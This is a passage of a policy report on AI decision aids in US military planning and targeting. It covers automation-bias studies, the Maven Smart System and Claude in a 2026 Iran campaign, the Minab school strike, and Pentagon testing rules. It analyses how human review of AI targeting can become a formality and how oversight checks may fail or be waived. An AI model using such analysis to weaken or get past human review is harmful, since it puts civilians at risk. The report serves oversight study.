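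If the operator instead asks the software for seven new plans, the total rises to almost 99. That assumes the new plans are as good on average as the old ones, but they may not be, because a tool that has failed to account for cloud once will probably do so again. An operator who knows why a plan is bad should tell the software or make the small correction by hand. Operators should be slow to rewrite a plan they merely dislike.

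The experiments in this meta-analysis used older models, and most of the tasks were simpler than planning an air operation. Writing a course of action is also partly a creative task, and human-AI combinations did better on creative tasks. The finding is still a good reason to measure how well operators and tools perform together before assuming that a person's approval improves safety.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

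Asking people to decide before they see the advice has some experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which broadly similar measures worked. But participants in the aircraft and drone studies answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice before answering, so deciding first may have reduced over-reliance, but it did not eliminate it.

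If operators in battle planning had to write their own plan before seeing the software's, the whole process would take at least 19 minutes and the software would save no time. It would be quicker for operators to list what any valid plan must allow for, such as cloud, fuel and friendly forces nearby, and then check the software's plan against the list. The Air Force could easily test this in a future DASH experiment.

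Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations, a popular remedy, had no significant effect on average. One reason may be that they help in some cases and harm in others. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. An operator can quickly check a line stating that a weapon needs a clear sky if the forecast is next to it. Several paragraphs on how well a plan serves the commander's intent are much harder to check and may only make the plan more persuasive.

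Displaying the software's confidence had no significant average effect in the meta-analysis either. The 2006 study that ACE's researchers cited did find a benefit, so displays may work when the figures are accurate. But a learned component's confidence is often least accurate in unfamiliar conditions, when an operator most needs it.

The evidence for training on known failures is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people followed more bad advice from automation that was consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. Seeing some failures may therefore keep people alert. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but do not isolate it.

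Ordinary use is a poor substitute for training. In the CSET paper that compared Patriot with Aegis, Kahn and colleagues write that car drivers often learn about driver-assistance systems just by using them, and can start misusing them after only a few encounters. In a study the paper cites, drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems. A battle manager who trained on the best DASH tool might trust a weaker one too much. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which would have to cover the ways each tool fails.

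When developers already know about an error, they should correct the software before asking people to watch for it. In the July experiment, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. In a batch of 6,000, that would remove at least 1,200 invalid recommendations, which is probably more than any training course could achieve. A simple rule could also reject infrared weapons whenever cloud covers the target, much as a run-time monitor blocks a dangerous command. Operators could then concentrate on errors that nobody has written a rule for, using information they can check quickly.

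### What the Air Force needs before it uses AI agents

The tools in these experiments gave advice, while an AI agent carries out several steps of a task itself, using other programs and data. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents.

The Air Force issued a doctrine note on using AI across its main missions in April 2025, according to JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025). The first DASH experiment took place the same month, so the note came too early to draw on the results of the series. Doctrine can matter more than individual operators' judgement. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues point out that official procedures can direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Army's decision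 to make automatic engagement Patriot's default had that effect in 2003.

The need for training has grown quickly. In 2025 a senior Pentagon official said that fewer than 50,000 of its roughly 3 million staff used AI in their jobs, The War Zone reported. By the summer of 2026 GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, had reached 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). The figures do not count exactly the same thing, but the increase is very large. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to these users, many of them may now know enough about AI to rely on it but too little to recognise its limits.

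The US Air Force has begun AI training for all airmen (Aviation A2Z, *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen*, 2026). The research organisation RAND urges it to go further and treat AI skills as part of its readiness for war. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, describes RAND's proposal for certificates that people can add to over time. For safety, such a certificate should require people to catch a tool's mistakes as well as operate it.

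Permissions determine what data an agent can see and what it can do without asking. Helfrich, who oversees the fighter programmes, would like agents to find acquisition data and send it to the people who need it, according to AFA's panel transcript *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. Aviation A2Z reports that the Air Force is testing AI that prepares promotion and award packages but does not choose who is promoted or given an award. That limit is sensible, but the software can still influence the decision. If a package leaves out something in a candidate's favour, the board may never know to ask about it.

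Combat planning needs tighter limits because errors accumulate when one step feeds the next. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the September tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If an agent did all 13 steps unchecked and got each one right 97% of the time, only 67% of its plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³). A check after each step that caught and corrected half of the mistakes would raise this to 82%.

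A second AI system may not provide an independent check. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too heavily on another program's assurances, much as people do with AI. Until the Air Force has measured how agents fail together, it should limit them to one or two steps at a time and have a person or a separately designed program check the result before they continue.

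## Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign: human review at the pace of AI targeting

The planning tools in Las Vegas worked on invented problems, but from 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, American staffs used AI to plan real strikes. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. With its help, the US military struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, including roughly 1,000 in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, missiles also hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

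Officials say that people make the decisions to strike. It is much less clear how much those people can check at the pace of AI targeting, and Minab has become the main test case. There is strong evidence that the US military used outdated information about the site, but most of the evidence about AI's role comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

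### From drone video to target lists

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video by computer, because the Pentagon was recording far more of it than its analysts could view. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project. Machine-learning models find possible targets in satellite and drone images, label them and mark each with a yellow box on the operator's screen. The system puts these detections on a single map with radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

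In one program, an operator can check a label, select the target, compare the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that staffs used to need eight or nine systems to do this and moved detections between them by hand.

The time this saves is a good argument for Maven. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped set up the project, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 22 minutes for analysis. If software cut data gathering to half the shift, the same analyst would have six hours, nearly 17 times as much. Commanders can use that time to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets.

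In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to Maven. (The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic and turned to other suppliers.) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that operators can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting and summarising large numbers of intelligence reports. Both accounts may be right, since the first describes what the system can do and the second what people mostly used it for.

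Staffs used it heavily. At one point they used about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) in a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. A heavy civilian user may use 250,000 a day, so this was equivalent to 80,000 such users. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war, so it is unclear how much of this work concerned targets.

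### The people between a proposed target and a strike

Targeting work on a fixed site, such as a naval base, starts long before a war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual steps, based largely on interviews with former military officials. Analysts study satellite images and other intelligence and add the site to a list that Central Command has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and a site that anyone had identified as a school would come off it.

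In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check again that the target is still legitimate. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images in detail. Commanders approve the strike, and afterwards analysts assess the damage.

Maven can speed up several of these steps without removing the people from them. But the detailed comparison of images is a weak point, because reviewers normally do it only if they are already suspicious. A reviewer looking at an old image of a military base has little reason to suspect that part of the base has become something else.

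### One target every 86 seconds

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of the whole force, and it does not mean that somebody approved each target in 86 seconds, because many reviewers can work at once. If N reviewers are on duty around the clock and do nothing else, the time available for each target is

t = N × 1,440 minutes ÷ targets per day.

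Over the 38 days, the average was about 342 targets a day, which allows nearly three times as much time per target as the first day's pace.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 14 hours |

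If two people must check every target separately, each gets half the time shown. Rejected targets also take time. If reviewers rejected one proposed target in five, they would have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, and the time for each would fall by a fifth.

The number of qualified reviewers in the Iran campaign is unknown. The nearest figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If a cell of 20 worked two 12-hour shifts, the ten people on duty could give each target 14 minutes of one person's time at the first day's pace. A cell of 2,000 could give each target 24 hours, because it would have 100 times as many people for the same number of targets. These figures are not estimates for Iran, and many of the 2,000 were probably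 not reviewers.

Sources also disagree about what the first day's figure counts. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, whereas Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000. CSIS calls the first day's pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say only that the pace was more than double that of the opening phase in 2003. The reduction in staff may therefore be a bigger change than the increase in strikes.

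The table probably overstates the time pressure for fixed targets. Staffs could have reviewed sites on a long-standing list weeks before the war, and spreading the final recheck over 48 hours would double the time for each site. The pressure is greater for moving targets and for lists drawn up during the fighting.

Giving every target equal time is a poor use of reviewers' time. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at any time over 24 hours, and 200 of the 1,000 records carry a warning that the intelligence is old. If the reviewers spend five minutes on each of the other 800, they have 52 minutes for each record with a warning. They could also leave the targets with warnings until the next day. Either approach works only if somebody acts on the warnings.

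### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base, but satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the school while staff were calling parents to collect their children.

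Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian harm, puts the death toll at between 157 and 168, including at least 123 children. It identified 157 of the dead by name. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, and some early reports put it at 175. At least 95 people were injured.

Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

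The government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but described the school as part of an active base. In July Trump said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive, according to Cohen's CNN investigation, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

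Outside bodies have been more definite. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Neither judgement depends on whether AI played a part, because commanders have to verify their targets with or without it.

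An officer from outside Central Command submitted an initial investigation report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were holding the nearly finished report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 26 November, three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

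### Old data, warnings and a check that Maven may not have made

Information that could have saved the school already existed. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and Reuters found that the school had a website and a local business listing. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which summarises American reporting from September.

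Cohen reports, citing CNN's sources, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway for "expediency" at the start of the war. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

Reports about AI's role have changed over time. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying the site would have come from the old target list, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

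In September Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI, citing officials involved in the unpublished review. It reported that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The view that a human made the final call is the personal belief of David Petraeus, a retired general, and not a finding of the investigation.

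Some coverage of the Bloomberg report overstated AI's role. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says that overreliance on AI contributed, together with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, although its headline suggests a single cause. The word "recommended" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Maven ranked a site that people had put on the list years earlier, or that a learned component classified the school as a military building. There is no public evidence that a vision model mislabelled the school or that Claude summarised its file wrongly. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target.

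If Bloomberg's account is right, people counted on a check that Maven was not making. Staff at Central Command would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Because nothing appears on the screen, this mistake is harder to notice than that of participants in the automation bias experiments, who followed wrong advice. The McCain's crew similarly misunderstood what the red button did, and there too part of the remedy was to teach people what the equipment does.

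The CNN and Bloomberg accounts suggest different remedies. If commanders saw the warnings and overrode them, another warning in Maven might have changed nothing. If the officers preparing the targets never saw the warnings because they expected Maven to show them, a warning there might have saved the school. Both could be true of different people, and the unpublished report should show who saw the warnings.

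Other staffs also needed to learn from the strike quickly. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned in interviews. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and had taken longer because the failures went back years. This explains why an outsider led the inquiry, but not why Central Command kept the early lessons from people who were still planning strikes. A force at war cannot pause as the Air Force did after the YFQ-42A crash, but it can tell its planners to recheck old records.

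### Whether approval has become a formality

Officials argue that people make the decisions and that AI helps them decide faster and better. Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley told a conference that humans and machines each make mistakes alone, and that he wants a team in which a person always considers the context and the legal intent. He also gave a plausible reason to expect fewer errors. Commanders now get new satellite images in minutes instead of hours, with possible targets marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). If the right reviewer had seen a recent image, the school might have been spared.

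The Pentagon has published much better evidence of speed than of accuracy. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had checked 39 incidents described in a New York Times article and that only Minab matched an American strike. This is weak evidence that there was only one error in 13,000 strikes, because Central Command was reviewing its own conduct, did so over a single weekend, and checked only incidents the newspaper had reported.

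Critics doubt that people have time to make a real decision. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that approval could become "a mere formality", Klare reports. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the combining of that intelligence. Kane and Chaudhry think that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

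Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. In his view, whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Unchallenged assumptions fit the Minab evidence better than rushed approvals do, because the false assumption there was probably years older than the war. More time per target would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at a recent image or search for the school online.

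Neither side has published the figures that would settle the argument, such as the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject. A low share, though, could mean either that the proposals are good or that reviewers are not really checking them. A better test would be to slip flawed records into an exercise, such as a clinic still listed as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch at 100, 300 and 1,000 targets a day. If the catch rate fell sharply as the pace rose, commanders would know how many reviewers they need, or how many targets to give the ones they have.

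### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

A person has to order each strike when Maven is used, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The debate about autonomous weapons is still relevant because it produced the best-known standard for judging whether a person's approval is meaningful.

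That standard is meaningful human control. It has no agreed definition, but its supporters want more than a person pressing a button. Bode and Watts's conditions for air defence are a good guide, and they require the operator to understand enough to question what the system proposes. A United Nations expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is the wrong aim for more autonomous systems because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They start from Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out their tasks.

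Hepworth and colleagues want people to direct AI-enabled systems in a way modelled on mission command, which most Western armed forces say they practise. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, the intended result and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet some of the principles of mission command only in certain contexts.

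For a targeting system like Maven, the two approaches would require different things:

| | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Shows the evidence for and against each target, with the date of every image | Lets the commander set limits that the software enforces, and shows every exception |
| Time | Enough to examine each target, so the number of reviewers caps the number of strikes | Enough to set the limits beforehand and to revise them as results come in |
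| Information | The sources behind this target, and what the software has not checked | How reliably the system follows such limits, with regular samples of its results |
| Authority to refuse | Any reviewer can hold a target without having to prove that it is civilian | The commander can narrow or withdraw the delegation, and staff can stop work that breaks the limits |

Under meaningful human control, a reviewer of the Minab strike would have needed a recent image, the analyst's note from 2019 and the power to hold the strike. Under meaningful human command, the commander might have banned strikes on any site without a recent image and a check for civilian use. Software could apply this rule to 1,000 records in seconds, with no lapses from fatigue, and it would be clear who had set the rule and who had waived it.

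Command also concentrates the risk, because a careless limit affects every target on the list, while a careless reviewer may let through one bad target. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders themselves set aside the warnings, so giving them more authority would not have helped unless somebody below them could refuse.

Trust is another difficulty, because mission command relies on subordinates to notice when an order no longer fits the facts. A soldier sent to attack a barracks who finds a playground there should stop and report back. Software makes that check only if someone has built it in. Bloomberg reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information as a competent junior officer would, but Palantir says this was never its job. Anyone commanding such a system first has to find out which problems it will report.

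The two approaches suit different targets. There may be no time to individually review a missile launcher that is about to fire, so the commander has to set good limits in advance, as with Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles. Analysts could have checked each fixed site, such as a naval base, individually at any time in the decade before the war, although the work would have been slow.

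## The United States' rules: fielding new models within 30 days

Before a commander can use a system like Maven, someone has to decide that its software is fit for the job. On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to make these decisions much faster. His AI strategy set a target of being able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that approval to run new software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer.

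The 30-day target is reasonable for office tasks and could make some combat software safer. It is harder to defend for software that advises people on the use of force. The older safety rules are less strict for such software, on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, and the Pentagon has halved the office best placed to check that assumption.

### The rules before 2025

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. By law, a major weapons programme must complete operational testing before moving beyond limited production.

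Weapons that choose their own targets must also comply with the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define which levels are appropriate. It is more specific about controls, which must show operators what they need to do and what the system will do itself. Patriot's "ready" setting was badly designed by that standard.

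Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A new version needs another review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This review is not required for weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode. All these weapons, including the exempt ones, still need realistic testing, as do later changes to them.

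The directive applies only to weapon systems. Maven probably falls outside it, because a person orders each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. If the Pentagon accepted that argument, the directive's rules on testing and clear controls could apply to targeting software as well as to missiles and drones.

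### How the safety standard treats software

The third part of the inherited system is MIL-STD-882, the safety standard whose risk matrix the first section described. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists autonomy and AI among the sources of hazard that a programme must assess under the standard.

Engineers rarely have a credible failure probability for a piece of software, so the standard's 2012 edition added a separate method for software. It still rates the severity of the possible accident but replaces the accident's probability with the degree of control the software has. The two ratings together give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work.

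| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
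| Influential: informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 drops the analysis of design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of these steps.

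A programme can leave some of this work undone if the right official accepts the risk. Incomplete work at index 1 counts as a high risk, which the service's top acquisition official must accept. At index 2 it counts as a serious risk, and at index 3 as a medium risk that the programme manager can accept.

This is a sensible way to divide limited effort, because software that can fire a missile by itself should get more scrutiny than software that draws a map. But the method depends on people classifying the software correctly, and it works less well for learned components than for ordinary code, because analysing a learned component's code reveals little about its behaviour.

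### When the safeguard is a person

If a program proposes targets and a wrong proposal could kill civilians, the severity is catastrophic. The program would be at index 1 if it launched weapons itself and nobody could intervene. If it only advises, its developers could argue that it belongs in the "redundant" category, at index 2, because reviewers, lawyers and commanders all check the proposal. They might even argue that it is "influential", at index 3, because no strike happens unless somebody orders it.

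Either way, the software gets a more favourable index because people review its proposals. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, reviewers might miss one of them or eight, but the index stays the same unless the safety team reclassifies the software.

The second case is quite possible. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, most of the participants a robot disagreed with gave up their first answer, even though the robot was guessing. Several checks may also amount to only one, because the analyst, the lawyer and the commander at Central Command can all make the same mistake if they look at the same old image.

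A safety team should therefore measure how many planted errors reviewers catch at a realistic pace before it counts their review as a safeguard when rating the software. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the team should rate the software almost as if it acted alone. The team should repeat the measurement after each update.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The office kept its legal duties, and under the directive it also sets standards for testing autonomous weapons, including tests after a weapon is modified.

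The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, issued the January 2026 strategy. It tells the chief digital and AI office to agree with vendors on a schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days". The Pentagon must therefore be able to update quickly, but the strategy does not order every unit to switch to every new model. It also makes speed of delivery a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that wanted longer for military testing could lose business.

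Hegseth's strategy also requires the AI office to track how fast projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect. The strategy does not require the office to count errors or how many of them operators catch. Heavy use can mean that a system is useful, but it can also mean that people trust it too much.

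A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules the department made for itself. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. Some of them probably are, but a test that finds a dangerous fault also delays a project, and a board set up to remove delays may find it hard to distinguish a useful test from a needless barrier.

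The strategy requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, tried to enforce limits on how the military used Claude, and sued the administration in March after the two sides failed to agree. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies that could supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company but gives evaluators many more models to understand.

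On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It orders an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and standard test methods by 3 October, along with training in what AI can and cannot do. It calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

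Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum mandates deploying new models within a month. Its public text contains no such deadline, only a call for buying procedures that bring in advanced models rapidly. The 30-day figure comes from the January strategy. Their complaint that nobody is clearly in charge of assurance is fairer. The memorandum assigns the test methods to the intelligence director and the defence secretary, acting through the National Security Agency, but it does not make any one office responsible for deciding whether a model is safe enough for a particular use.

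One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause probably had another purpose, and according to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations links it to the Anthropic dispute. But it is also useful for safety because it should stop vendors from quietly replacing a model that the military has already tested. However, a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault would need permission to correct it, so contracts should provide a fast way to get that permission.

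Under the strategy, Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", covering areas such as drone swarms, battle-management agents and simulation, and gave them until July to hold their first demonstrations with users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. One of the seven, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use by then, but the missed deadline suggests that a deadline and a power to waive rules are not enough to get difficult systems ready.

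The push for speed continued in the autumn. In September, new procedures for writing software with AI took effect (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster approval could save lives at bases under drone attack. However, Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, and crews using the new weapons will still have to avoid doing the same.

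### What the board cannot waive

The board cannot waive statutory requirements, such as operational testing for major programmes, or set aside the law of war. But much of the older safety system is department policy, which the board can waive.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major programmes before full production | Statute | Congress |
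| A team to assess AI models by June 2026, and an assessment framework by June 2027 | Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Congress |
| Telling Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09 and waivers under it | Defence acts for fiscal 2024 and 2026 | Congress |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy defence secretary, for urgent military need |
| Analysis and testing of software by safety index | MIL-STD-882 | The department |
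| New models within 30 days | January 2026 strategy | The defence secretary |

On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of MIL-STD-882 for an AI project. It is less clear whether the board could override Directive 3000.09, which has its own waiver procedure. The presidential memorandum gives some protection because it ranks above a departmental strategy and calls for "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing. But it leaves officials to decide what counts as rigorous.

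Legal protection is also weakest where new models are likely to arrive fastest. The law on operational testing was written for tanks, ships and aircraft, and a new language model added to an existing planning tool is unlikely to count as a major programme. Courtney points out that the assessment framework will come too late for the pace-setting projects.

Congress could fill this gap with a short list of checks that the board may not waive. It has shown some interest. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, although the panel's approval does not make them law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

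### The case for speed

Hegseth's strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes admit, because a delay leaves people using the old model, which also makes mistakes.

Maven's vision software, for example, had been trained mostly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly when American staff tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine in 2022. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, uses this case to show how fragile learned systems are. The case also shows why a force that moves to a new theatre needs new models quickly, since a six-month approval process would have left staff using unsuitable software for another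 six months.

An example with invented numbers shows how many errors a delay in approval can add. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles a day. The old version gets 5% wrong and the new one 3%. Approving the new version in one month instead of six avoids 200 errors a day for about 150 days, or 30,000 errors.

Now suppose the fast approval has a one-in-five chance of missing a fault that the slow one would have caught, and that this fault raises the error rate from 3% to 10%. The fault would add 700 errors a day, or an expected 140 a day given the one-in-five chance. The fast approval still leads to fewer expected errors overall if somebody finds and fixes the fault within 214 days (30,000 ÷ 140).

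This result favours fielding models quickly, but only if someone is looking for the fault. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error from the fault did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit would fall from 214 days to 21. A model that sometimes overlooks a truck should not go through the same approval as one that sometimes labels a clinic as a barracks.

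Rivals also adapt, and one that learns to fool a detector will keep doing so until somebody replaces it. The strategy aims for updates that arrive faster than the enemy can change tactics, and for feedback from operators within days, which Hawley and Ding would both welcome. Colonel Helfrich made a related argument about crashing prototypes of drone wingmen. That argument applies to language models only during testing, because once staff use a model to plan real strikes, the mistakes they learn from harm other people.

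Some of the current delay adds little safety. The three to six months Courtney describes are for an authorisation to operate, which mainly concerns whether software is secure enough to run on a network. The Army may need a new assessment for each setting where it uses the same tool. If the Air Force certified software that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Sharing that evidence would save time without removing any useful tests.

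### Who will do the testing

The main argument against fielding models this quickly is that the Pentagon has added models without increasing its ability to evaluate them. Kane and Chaudhry say it has not added enough evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match its eight vendors. They support removing old barriers, but they also want the Pentagon to build that capacity.

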